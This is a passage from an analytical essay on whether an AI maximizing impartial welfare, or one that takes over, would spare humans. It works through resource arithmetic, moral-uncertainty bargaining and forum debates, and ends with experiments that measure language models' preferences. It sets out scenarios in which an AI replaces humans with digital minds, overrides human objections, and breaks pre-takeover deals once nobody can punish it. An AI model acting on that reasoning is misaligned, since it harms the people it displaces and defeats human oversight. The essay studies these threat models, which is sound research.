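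Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question of sentience by counting systems with observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. Shiller estimates how many of these systems people will want, as friends, secretaries or game characters, and separately how many the world's chips could run. The median estimate from demand is about 5 million in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Many of these systems would be switched off most of the time; for example, Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for six hours a week.

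In these forecasts, the number of digital minds is limited mainly by demand, since Shiller expects there to be enough computing power for most uses. Demand would not limit an AI that wanted as much welfare as possible. Shiller's moderate estimate from computing power assumes that digital minds get only 0.01% of the total available, which would still support about 530 million of them in 2035. All of it would support more than five trillion. But the estimate assumes that each mind uses only about as much computation as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023 that few people think is sentient.

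## Whether an impartial maximizer would leave humans a small share

An AI that only adds up welfare would get more of it by using the Earth than by leaving it to us, even if it already had the rest of the galaxy. Such an AI could presumably spare the Earth, since keeping humanity alive would take very little of what it could own. But it would need some reason to do so other than how little it would give up.

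### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get all the resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian ranks B first, but C is about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human point of view, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as good, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% of its wealth would be far more than humanity has today.

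The 90% figure looks roughly right if extra resources matter less to people the more they already have. On the logarithmic scale used in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. According to *No easy eutopia*, our civilization could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars like the Sun, they put out about $4 \times 10^{34}$ times as much energy as humanity uses now, or 34.6 tenfold increases. Policy C gives humans 30.6 of those increases, or 88% of what A gives them.

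C is especially attractive to people who don't know which side will get its way. If a coin flip will decide between A and B, a total utilitarian and someone who cares only about humans can each expect about half the value of the best possible outcome by their own standards. With C, the total utilitarian gets 99.99% of that value and the other person gets about 90%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want to make C more likely and both A and B less likely, as a hedge against being wrong about morality and a compromise between parties who might otherwise fight. They would also include measures against the mass production of misery, even if these left humans somewhat worse off.

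They don't recommend handing everything to super-beneficiaries and letting humanity perish, although simple utilitarianism implies this once such beings exist. An AI that held the theory without reservations would choose B over C if it could have either.

### Why 99.99% isn't enough for a maximizer

Let $x$ be the share of resources $R$ that goes to humans, and let $e_h$ and $e_d$ be the welfare that humans and digital minds get from each unit. Total welfare is

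$$W(x) = R\,[x e_h + (1-x)e_d] = R e_d - xR(e_d - e_h).$$

If digital minds are more efficient, every increase in $x$ lowers the total, so the best share for humans is exactly zero. As a fraction of the best total, the loss is

$$x\left(1 - \frac{e_h}{e_d}\right),$$

which is always smaller than $x$. Shulman and Bostrom's 99.99% is therefore correct. But a maximizer doesn't stop when it gets close to the maximum. If humans held a billionth of the resources, it would still gain by taking that billionth.

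In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) makes a similar point about an AI that doesn't care about humans. Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. An AI that cared about welfare would be more like a philanthropist who refuses you the $77 because the money could help a million other people.

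The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts. If a digital mind ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, that would power about 9 quadrillion minds, or roughly a million for every living human. This assumes that the AI captures all the light and wastes none of it. If it captured only a fifth and each mind needed the 714 watts it would draw on H100 chips, the sunlight would still power about 49 trillion minds, or 6,000 per human.

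The AI could keep people alive on much less power. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone.

| What the AI leaves to humans | Power in watts | Minds it gives up, at 20 watts each | Minds given up per living human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for human bodies alone | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | 40 billion | 5 |
| As much energy as humanity uses today | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | about 1 trillion | 120 |
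| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 9 quadrillion | about 1 million |
| 0.01% of the Sun's output | $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 240 billion |

The option that uses the least energy would need more than 800 gigawatts in practice, because crops turn only a small part of the light they receive into food. People would also have to live in something like a sealed shelter. Policy C would give humans far more. Even if the AI had only the Sun's energy to divide, 0.01% of it would be about 220,000 times the sunlight Earth gets now.

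### Bostrom's reserve for humans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, in the hope that it could work this out better than we can. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes his warning that this could end badly. If an act is right only when no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might follow our instruction by turning the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. We would probably all die, because running human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

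Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve for us, "say, the Milky Way". A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, and we could build civilizations in ours that might last for billions of years. He concedes that this preference doesn't put acting rightly above everything else, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Haggstrom doubts that keeping the Milky Way for humans would be only a small loss. He argues that the decision affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the hedonium everywhere else is irrelevant. Keeping the galaxy might give us $10^{24}$ thriving beings instead of $10^{45}$ even happier ones. Calling this a small loss because the universe is large seems to him like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. But like Bostrom, he would prefer to keep the galaxy for humans,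 and he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were really his.

On the total view, Haggstrom is right, because the value of a life in one galaxy doesn't depend on how many lives there are in the others. The preserve is therefore an exception to the total view. A person deciding what to tell an AI can make that exception. But if we have already told the AI to do what is right, and it concludes that total hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, it will judge the preserve to be wrong, so anyone who wants a preserve has to ask for it beforehand.

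Ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, asked utilitarians online whether they accept the killing in Suboptimal Earth, and the same page of Bostrom's book came up in the discussion. Carl Shulman, who wrote about the three policies with Bostrom, answered that he isn't a utilitarian, though he has more sympathy for consequentialism than most people do. He agreed with Bostrom that failing to leave existing beings one galaxy, let alone one solar system, would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident". He added that even people fully convinced of consequentialism would have wanted to commit in advance to leaving them that share. Both points might not apply to an AI that was certain of its values and already in control, because an AI can be overconfident only if it has reason to doubt its values, and it gains from a commitment only while it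 still needs cooperation.

### Extra weight for people who already exist

Shulman and Bostrom mention views that give existing people some extra weight without putting them first in every case. Suppose an AI multiplies the welfare of each existing person by a weight $m$. It will leave resources with that person if $m$ is greater than the number of equally happy digital minds that those resources could run. If digital minds were as energy-efficient as brains, a weight of 10 would justify the 100 watts that a body needs. The AI would need a weight above 120 to let us keep using as much energy as we do now, and about a million to leave us the sunlight. A modest weight might therefore let us survive but not keep the Earth. This is a difficulty for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's claim that a tiny amount of kindness toward humans would be enough.

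This protection holds even if the AI is certain of its values and has no rival, because the extra weight is one of those values. But an AI with strictly impartial concern for welfare gives humans no extra weight. The protection could also be temporary. If the AI gives extra weight only to people alive when it takes over, their grandchildren will have to compete with digital minds on equal terms. Humanity could then disappear gradually, unless the AI also gave weight to people's wish for descendants.

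### Diminishing returns

An AI could value the nine-quadrillionth happy mind less than the first and still leave humans nothing. If it valued outcomes by the square root of *total* welfare, for example, the plan with the largest total would also have the largest square root, so it would choose the same plan. Diminishing returns help humans only if they apply separately to humans and to digital minds, as in Hong's theory, where the best plan leaves humans some share.

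On MacAskill's Saturation View, more of the same kind of experience adds less and less value. But in a reply to comments on the theory, MacAskill explains that we should still start with whichever life has the most welfare per unit of resources. Copies of that life keep nearly their full value for so long that it might be a very long time before resources went to human lives.

An AI might also think that there is a limit to how good things can get. *No easy eutopia* explains why this often makes no practical difference. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations, then anything done from Earth changes the total only slightly. Value is almost linear over such a small range, so the AI would behave as if it were linear everywhere.

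The limit matters more if it applies only to what the AI itself adds. Suppose that filling $g$ galaxies with happy minds has a value of $g/(g+1)$. The first galaxy adds 0.5, and the 20-billionth adds about $2.5 \times 10^{-21}$. If the AI cared about nothing else, it would still take that last galaxy from humans, because a tiny gain is better than none. But even a very faint separate concern for humans could easily outweigh that gain. This would protect humans even if the AI had certainty and total power, because the protection comes from what the AI values. But the essay raises serious theoretical problems for limits of this kind, and we have no particular reason to expect an AI to have one.

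### Doubt about which theory is right

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 99% chance that total utilitarianism is correct and a 1% chance that what matters is for humans to keep the Milky Way. The usual proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting the value of an act under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, and adding up the results. Say that a galaxy of digital minds is worth 1 according to total utilitarianism, and that keeping the Milky Way for humans is worth $U$ according to the other theory. Humans keep the galaxy only if

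$$0.01\,U > 0.99, \quad \text{so} \quad U > 99.$$

Philosophers disagree about whether we can compare units of value between moral theories, so it is hard to say whether $U$ is 10 or 10,000. A theory on which enormous value is at stake can also dominate the calculation even if it is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom note that an agent could therefore give everything to super-beneficiaries while thinking that this was unlikely to be the best use of the resources. They find it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set something aside for existing humans.

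In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant offer an alternative that suits humans better. The agent imagines a representative for each theory and gives each a share of the resources equal to the agent's confidence in that theory. The representatives can trade if both would gain. To work out what they would agree on, the agent uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal.

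In our example, the human-centered representative starts with 1% of every galaxy but cares about only one of them. It offers its claims on all the others in return for the rest of the Milky Way. If $x$ is the part of the Milky Way that goes to humans, the product of the gains is

$$(x - 0.01)(2 \times 10^8 - x),$$

which is largest at $x = 1$. Humans keep the whole galaxy, and the utilitarian representative gains the equivalent of nearly 200 million others.

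Unlike expected choiceworthiness, this method doesn't require a common unit. Multiplying all the utilitarian values by a quadrillion multiplies the product of the gains by a quadrillion but doesn't change the best $x$, so claims about $10^{45}$ happy beings can't outweigh everything else. The method works most easily for things that can be divided, such as galaxies and sunlight. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that nobody can half-push a man in front of a trolley, and an AI deciding whether to kill someone faces the same problem.

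Philosophers haven't settled which method is better. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness in an early draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, but they left the question open in the published version.

Neither method protects humans from an AI that is certain the human-centered theory is wrong. The theory would then add nothing to the expected value, and its representative would start with nothing to trade. An AI trying to do what is right might stay uncertain for a long time. But an AI that simply *wants* as much welfare as possible may not care which moral theory is correct, just as someone who loves chess doesn't need proof that chess is valuable.

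### Deals made before the AI is in control

Actual bargains may be more promising than hypothetical ones. In *Moral Trade*, Ord points out that people with different moral views can sometimes make a trade that each side thinks makes the world better. Humans and a utilitarian AI would be good trading partners because humans care about Earth in particular, while the AI doesn't mind where its happy minds are. One possible deal in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and every other accessible galaxy to total utilitarians. The two sides would have little to trade if both wanted as many resources as possible for quite different purposes.

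How much humans could demand depends on how likely they are to win a fight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* proposes dividing things according to each side's chance of winning outright. Suppose an AI that fought would get everything with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If value is linear in resources, the AI should accept any deal that leaves it more than a fraction $p$ of them. An AI that was 99.9999% sure of winning should therefore be willing to give up almost a millionth of the resources. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if fighting used no resources, it would make sense for the AI to fight over Earth's sunlight only if it thought its chance of losing was below half a billionth.

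This is a good argument for making a deal early, but it doesn't ensure that the AI will keep it. Once nobody can punish the AI, it would increase total welfare by taking everything back. In the discussion that Ngo started, Shulman argued that utilitarians should modify their ideology and bind themselves in advance, because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. Simon Knutsson, whose paper had prompted the discussion, asked about a dictator who had made no such commitment and could now kill and replace everyone. Shulman replied that even this dictator would have practical reasons for restraint, such as the possibility of meeting aliens or of living in a computer simulation built to study such behavior. But he accepted that one could describe a case without these reasons, in which the dictator would commit atrocities. He concluded that everyone else should stop such a person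 from gaining power.

Forethought suggests that superintelligence might make iron-clad contracts possible, but it lists concentrated power as one obstacle to moral trade. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and who will design their successors to want the same. They compare this to protecting white rhinos and the British royal family, which are also minorities with expensive needs. They worry it may be wrong to design minds to consent to an arrangement, but they note that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences.

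If that plan worked, the minds in charge would no longer be maximizing welfare alone. A promise can protect humans from an AI with no rival only if the AI has come to value keeping it for its own sake or has made itself unable to break it.

### Being useful

Shulman and Bostrom's bleak conclusion about simple utilitarianism applies only once humans are no longer useful. The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that we might stay useful, since two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's labor is worth more than the land it lives on. When cars replaced horses, some horses were sent to the glue factory because their labor was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

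The energy that supports one person at today's level of consumption could run 120 digital minds, so a welfare-maximizing AI would keep supporting that person at that level only if this did more good than running all 120. Early on, people who operate its power stations might easily meet that standard. A very capable AI might still want some of us as evidence about what sentience requires, but a few thousand people would probably be enough, and it might not need even them once it had its answer. Being useful could protect people even if the AI were certain about morality, but an AI that could do everything for itself, and had no rival whom humans could help, would have little use for us.

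## Whether an AI's care would become impartial on reflection

An AI that cared even a little about living humans could spare them no matter how powerful it became, but only as long as it kept caring. If it examined its values and tried to make them consistent, it might start with some concern for people and end up wanting as much welfare as possible. Most of the evidence on whether this would happen comes from the conclusions people reach when they reflect on whom they care about and why.

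### Christiano's case for slight kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes a common intuition that an AI would care about us at least a tiny bit. Paul Christiano defended a version of this in 2023, in comments on another Soares post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares warns there that a clever AI won't automatically want a rich future full of different kinds of beings. Christiano found that defensible, but he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident that an AI that took over would kill everyone. He estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions.

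Christiano used "kindness" to mean respect for existing agents, including those too weak to demand it. A kind person cares whether the cows that already exist get what they want, while someone who merely liked the look of cows might replace them with more attractive cow-shaped objects. Christiano measured kindness by the share of resources an agent would spend on it, and thought humanity would spend well over a millionth. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He found it odd to be confident that the next smart minds would be a million times less kind than humans, since humans are the only smart minds we know.

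Yudkowsky argued that human kindness came from about ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favors and our habit of using empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if so many separate things produce kindness, it can't be very hard to produce. An AI would lack some of these causes but have others, because it learns to imitate people who are often kind, and its developers expect it to seem kind. He did find one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness is a serious liability in enough of that training, the AI will eventually lose it.

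Christiano also thinks a mind with many varied preferences has more chances of being slightly kind. Suppose a mind has $N$ separate preferences and each has a probability $q$ of being a kind one. The probability that at least one is kind is

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

If $q$ is one in a million and $N$ is a million, this is about 63%. If $N$ is ten million, it is above 99.99%. But the formula assumes that the preferences are independent, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny in their *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. People who want to preserve nature would probably still edit it if they could, for instance by giving anesthetic to animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to make some edits.

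### Soares on the many ways to care

Soares renamed Christiano's attitude "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. He agreed that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in precisely the right way might well give living humans an enjoyable future. But he objected that there are many other ways to satisfy someone's preferences. An AI might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people survived their own wishes. It might act on what people say they want, what their behavior suggests they want, or what they would want if they were wiser. If it were satisfying a baby's preferences, it would also have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

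He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would teach it about friendship rather than simply fulfill its desires. More generally, an agent may refuse to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if the same resources could produce something similar but better.

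Christiano answered that decent helpers try something else if the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike the help. He allowed that some utilitarians who hadn't reflected might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he called this an unusual feature of utilitarians. Most people would ask the beneficiaries and, on learning that they don't want to be murdered, wouldn't murder them. In practice, respecting someone's preferences usually means leaving them some control over their own life, which doesn't require a theory of what they would want if they were perfectly wise.

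Soares said he had been imagining a more gradual process, in which people agree to each change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. Another commenter asked why a helper who was worried about this couldn't leave the aliens alone. By the end, Soares had changed his view slightly. He now gave at least a one in a thousand chance that AIs' drives commonly turn out to include caring about existing agents, in which case an AI might keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them.

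Christiano seems to me to have the stronger argument about killing. "Don't kill people who are begging you not to" is much easier to get right than "make people's lives go well over the next million years", and most of Soares's examples concern the harder task. The fish example is the exception, because the helper in it prefers a better creature to the one that exists.

### Habryka and the gods

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that an AI that started out kind would stay kind. He thought that after enough reflection he himself would, more likely than not, give no special consideration to beings who "happened to have been alive in 2022" over others who could have been alive and seemed "cooler". An AI's care for humans might similarly shift to an ideal human whom no living person resembles. His admittedly speculative example was a language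 model that cares most about minds even better than ours at producing internet text.

Christiano replied that this amounted to claiming that people, if they thought for long enough, would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with something better. He doubted that humanity would stamp out 99% of its kindness to existing agents "in favor of utilitarian optimization", and expected ordinary people to doubt it too.

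Habryka objected to that label. He expected to examine his own instinct for kindness and find that it had never been an instinct to give special treatment to whoever was alive. He wasn't predicting that he would weigh kindness against total welfare and choose welfare. He doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, so he might end up caring about some archetype of a rat that isn't much like a real one. An AI might find it just as unclear what humans want.

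Christiano then suggested that "impartial" might be a more charitable word than "utilitarian", but he still thought "utilitarian" was fair. He saw two attitudes as key features of utilitarianism that are very rare elsewhere. One is giving the same consideration to existing creatures and to creatures nobody has made yet, and the other is being willing to leave the existing ones without even a trillionth of the available resources.

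In reply, Habryka imagined someone from a pre-modern era who finds it weird that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. We stopped because we learned more about the world and "gods" was no longer a useful concept for describing what we care about, not because we became harsh or impartial toward them. Habryka still likes the gods, but not in the way he likes people. He expects words such as "agent", "existing" and "preferences" to stop being useful in much the same way.

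The analogy has an obvious weakness. People stopped making offerings to the gods because they decided the gods didn't exist, whereas an AI that studied humans more closely would find that we exist and object to being replaced. But the AI could plausibly give up an idea that protects us, that the person who wakes up tomorrow is the same person who went to sleep. Some philosophers already think there is no deep fact about this. If an AI agreed, it might see little difference between letting someone live and replacing them with a new, happier person.

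Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he found Habryka's prediction about people implausible. He said that after reflection he might want to end spare copies of himself and use the resources for something better, partly because his present self would accept that decision, but he would probably still keep humans alive if they preferred not to die. He also pointed out that people will make promises and trades before they have finished reflecting, so values that wouldn't survive reflection could still have lasting effects. Habryka thought this missed his point, because it relied on a conventional notion of preferences that he didn't expect to survive.

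### Three ways an AI's care could change

People in this exchange often argue past each other because an AI's concern for people could change in three separate ways:

- *Widening.* The AI comes to care about every sentient being, including animals and digital minds.
- *From wants to welfare.* It stops deferring to what beings want and instead tries to produce as much welfare as it can.
- *Counting possible beings.* It gives the welfare of beings it could create the same weight as the welfare of beings who exist.

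The case of the five thousand islanders, whose land and sunlight could support fifty million digital minds instead, shows that each change matters.

| How the AI's care has changed | What it does about the islanders |
|---|---|
| Widening only | Leaves them alone, as it would leave digital minds alone |
| Widening, and from wants to welfare | May run their lives against their will, but sees no gain in creating the fifty million |
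| Widening, and counting possible beings | Would like the fifty million to exist, but won't override the islanders' refusal to die |
| From wants to welfare, and counting possible beings, for humans only | May replace them with happier humans, but not with nonhuman minds |
| All three | Kills them and runs the fifty million |

In a world that contains only humans, the AI has a reason to replace them with digital minds only if all three changes occur. Once many digital minds exist, the first two are enough.

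Of the ways care might change on reflection, human history gives the best evidence for a widening of concern to more beings, which wouldn't by itself give an AI a reason to replace humans. Someone who gives up meat after thinking about pigs has come to care about pigs without wanting to replace farmers with happier beings. One commenter under Soares's post loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not "bat an eyelid" at a future with no chickens. This kind of care protects living chickens but not the survival of their species. It would do more to preserve humanity, because people often want grandchildren.

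Yudkowsky and Soares themselves care about a wide range of minds but reject replacing anyone. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the same 2025 supplement, they say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it, but they call it "supervillain behavior" to kill everyone who gets in the way of one's vision for the future. Their position is close to the one in the third row of the table.

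Soares's fish and aliens mainly illustrate a change from caring about what a creature wants to caring about its welfare, or about some other idea of what is good for it. Habryka's comments are mainly about possible beings. Neither predicts that an AI will care about the total amount of welfare. A concept that breaks down unpredictably could leave an AI with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that even if a young AI had some concern for free people, that concern wouldn't survive the AI's reflection. But they think the result would probably be galaxies with nobody in them, and they reprint a parable of Soares's in which an AI burns every human for fuel and fills the universe with puppet shows that have no audience. So their arguments give us reason to doubt that an AI's kindness would save us, but little reason to think it would turn into impartial concern for welfare.

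In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that misaligned AIs that took over would have about an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else rewarded them for it. He put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. A critic in the comments compared slight caring to a mild liking for apples, arguing that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time.

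Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant being willing to accept a small loss, not having a weak preference that any better option would override. He conceded that a mind that cared *only* about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who just happened to be using the matter first. But humans often care about more than that. He thought even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

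He also considered that training might give an AI some strange preference about living humans that amounted to killing them. He thought this less likely because an AI that reflected would probably come to endorse something less specific. But if reflection removes specific bad preferences about living people, it might remove specific good ones too, which would weaken his own case.

### What utilitarians say about being replaced

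Utilitarians have already reached an impartial view by thinking about morality, so their answers are a little evidence of where such thinking leads. When Ngo asked them in 2019 about the killing in Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth, several accepted it. One wrote that he would sooner give up his intuitions than the utilitarian framework. Adelstein, the critic of Eigenism, later added that he also accepts this unwelcome implication.

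The fullest defense of replacement came from a commenter who distrusts moral intuitions about particular cases because evolution explains many of them. He starts from the premises that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity doesn't. To support the second, he asks why it would be bad if something vaporized you in your sleep and a perfect copy appeared a millisecond later. He argues that these premises, together with others he considers plausible, lead to utilitarianism and make replacement acceptable.

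Another participant applied this to killing. Suppose nobody strictly persists through time, so that the Anna who falls asleep tonight and the Anna who would wake tomorrow are different individuals. Tonight's Anna will be gone by morning whatever we do, so we are only choosing whether to create another Anna or a happier stranger, and most people think it is better to create the happier of two possible people. Tonight's Anna may want tomorrow's to exist, but on this view that doesn't matter, because she will never experience getting her wish or being denied it. This is the dissolving concept that would make Habryka's analogy work. But the argument also needs the premise that only experiences count, because if it matters in itself whether people get what they want, the wish of tonight's Anna still counts.

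The same participant suggested that, if people do persist, a utilitarian can avoid the problem by adding up the welfare in each whole life and then averaging across lives. Suppose each year of life is worth 1. Letting Anna live to 80 gives an average of 80. Killing her at 40 and creating someone else who lives for 40 years gives an average of 40, although the total is the same. This protects Anna from being replaced by someone no happier than she is, but not from being replaced by Hong's digital minds, which are so much happier that they would raise the average anyway.

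Another participant objected that the case confuses ranking worlds with deciding what to do, since a utilitarian would rank a world with both the humans and the newcomers above a world with only the newcomers. That ranking holds if there is room for both, but step 4 assumes that humans occupy resources the newcomers could use. Wei Dai, also a participant, proposed a version in which nearly all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe before someone invents happier beings, so the humans can make way voluntarily. Someone who replied found this much less repugnant, because those humans would be acting on their own beliefs and wouldn't necessarily be harming anyone else.

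These answers show that some people can come to accept replacement through reflection, but not how common this is, because they come from a handful of volunteers on one forum who were in no position to kill anybody. Knutsson could name only a few living academic philosophers who hold the traditional theory, and couldn't recall any who had discussed the argument. He also noted that utilitarianism may require its followers to say whatever has the best results, so some might accept the killing and deny it. Ngo said he would be dismayed if many people in that community hid their moral views to make a better impression.

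### Barnett on a future without humans

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that utilitarians lack a good reason to prefer a human future. Many effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, support delaying AI because extinction would destroy nearly all future value. Barnett thinks this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but not for AIs that take over and build their own civilization. If those AIs are sentient, a consistent utilitarian should have no built-in preference for humans over them. Barnett suspects that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated attachment to the human species.

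He grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, for instance by showing that AIs would feel nothing or would suffer terribly. He thinks people rarely provide evidence for such claims.

Critics replied that we can't assume an AI civilization would be worth as much as ours. One said he values human civilization above an AI civilization that had killed everyone. Barnett answered that, given this uncertainty, AIs could turn out to have more moral value than humans as easily as less.

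In a related discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a toy model to explain why somebody with particular values should prefer humans. Suppose that a million different values are compatible with human moral concepts, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI that represents human values equally gives Shah's a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI instead picks $S$ of the million at random. The chance that it picks his is $S$ in a million, and if it does, his values get a weight of $1/S$. The expected weight is

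$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

a thousand times less. The same calculation applies if we replace Shah's values with utilitarianism.

Barnett replied that each generation of humans also differs from the last, and that utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago. He also suspects that "create lots of good experiences" is simple enough for many kinds of minds to arrive at. Shah thought some humans are utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that an AI might lack these. Barnett thinks AIs will probably feel pleasure and pain, and that they could turn out more utilitarian than humans.

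Barnett sees this as a reason to worry less about AI, but it is also what we would expect if steps 2 and 3 of the replacement argument are right. If Shah is right, an unaligned AI is less likely to replace us out of concern for welfare, but it could still destroy us for another reason.

Barnett defends the claim that a human-free future could be as good as ours, but his own values aren't purely impartial either. He describes them as a mix of utilitarian concern and attachment to particular people, including his family, his friends and many others now alive. He thinks it would be a moral disaster if AIs killed everyone, even if the AIs were just as valuable. This attachment is also part of why he opposes delaying AI, since advanced AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people alive today. On his figures, a ten-year pause could lead to the loss of 680 million lives, about 8.3% of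 the world's population, while cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%.

### From human reflection to an AI's

Somebody who becomes a utilitarian usually keeps everything else they care about. In the 2019 discussion, Ngo distinguished moral preferences, which people want everyone to share and try to make consistent, from personal ones, such as the wish not to die. He would call someone a utilitarian even if they mostly followed their personal preferences. A human utilitarian therefore has friends and habits to hold them back when utilitarianism implies they should do something monstrous. An AI might learn utilitarianism from human writing without acquiring these restraints, or it might absorb so much ordinary morality that utilitarianism never overrides its other values. Tests on current models can measure only what they prefer now, not what they would prefer after long reflection.

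An AI might also protect its kindness on purpose. A commenter under Soares's post argued that agents don't knowingly undergo a process whose result would horrify them, so an AI that began with any kindness would steer its reflection toward something recognizably kind. Habryka agreed that the AI wouldn't be horrified, but expected that he himself would be. He gave the example of the many effective altruists who have reasoned their way to hedonistic utilitarianism and are comfortable with the result, though he finds their reasoning deeply horrifying.

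That example supports Habryka's view that people can reach very different conclusions on reflection, even if they share a language and a culture. It also limits how confident he can be. If small initial differences lead to large ones, we can't infer that an AI will drop its concern for existing people just because Habryka expects to drop his, and Christiano can't infer that it will keep that concern just because most people would. The commenter's argument is strongest against a sudden change the AI can foresee, and weaker against a long series of small revisions that each seem reasonable at the time. Soares had the same worry about people who accept an AI's help one step at a time.

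Human reflection also takes place among people who can object to its results. In a later discussion of the same exchange, one commenter argued that people learned to care for each other well only because generations of those who were cared for badly complained, resisted and sometimes forced their carers to change. The commenter thought a medieval lord with unlimited power would probably have made even his own loved ones miserable. An AI still under human oversight would get some of this correction. If it did most of its reflecting after taking control, the people it proposed to replace could still object, but this would make a difference only if the AI already cared about their objections.

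## Experiments on how language models weigh humans against AIs

Researchers can measure what today's language models prefer. The results bear on whether a model cares about humans at all (step 1), whether it adds up welfare (step 3) and whether it has other values that would protect people (step 5). A preference for AIs isn't enough to support the argument, because a model might favor AIs for reasons unrelated to impartial concern, such as liking whatever resembles itself.

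### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times and reversed the order for half of the trials.

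From the answers they computed a "utility" for every outcome. In this research the word means a score for how strongly a model prefers something, not how well anyone's life goes, so a completely selfish model would have utilities too. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the method treats each score as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

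$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability.

Suppose a model chooses to save 10 people in country A over 10 people in country B in 16 of 20 trials, or 80% of the time. If both variances are 0.5, the denominator is 1, and the gap between the means must be about 0.84, because $\Phi(0.84) \approx 0.8$.

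To get an exchange rate, the researchers vary the number of people, $N$, and fit a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

If both curves have the same slope $a$, one life in A is worth $e^{0.84/a}$ lives in B. That is 2.3 lives if the slope is 1, and 10 if it is 0.365. A fairly mild preference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model's utility rises only slowly with the number of people saved.

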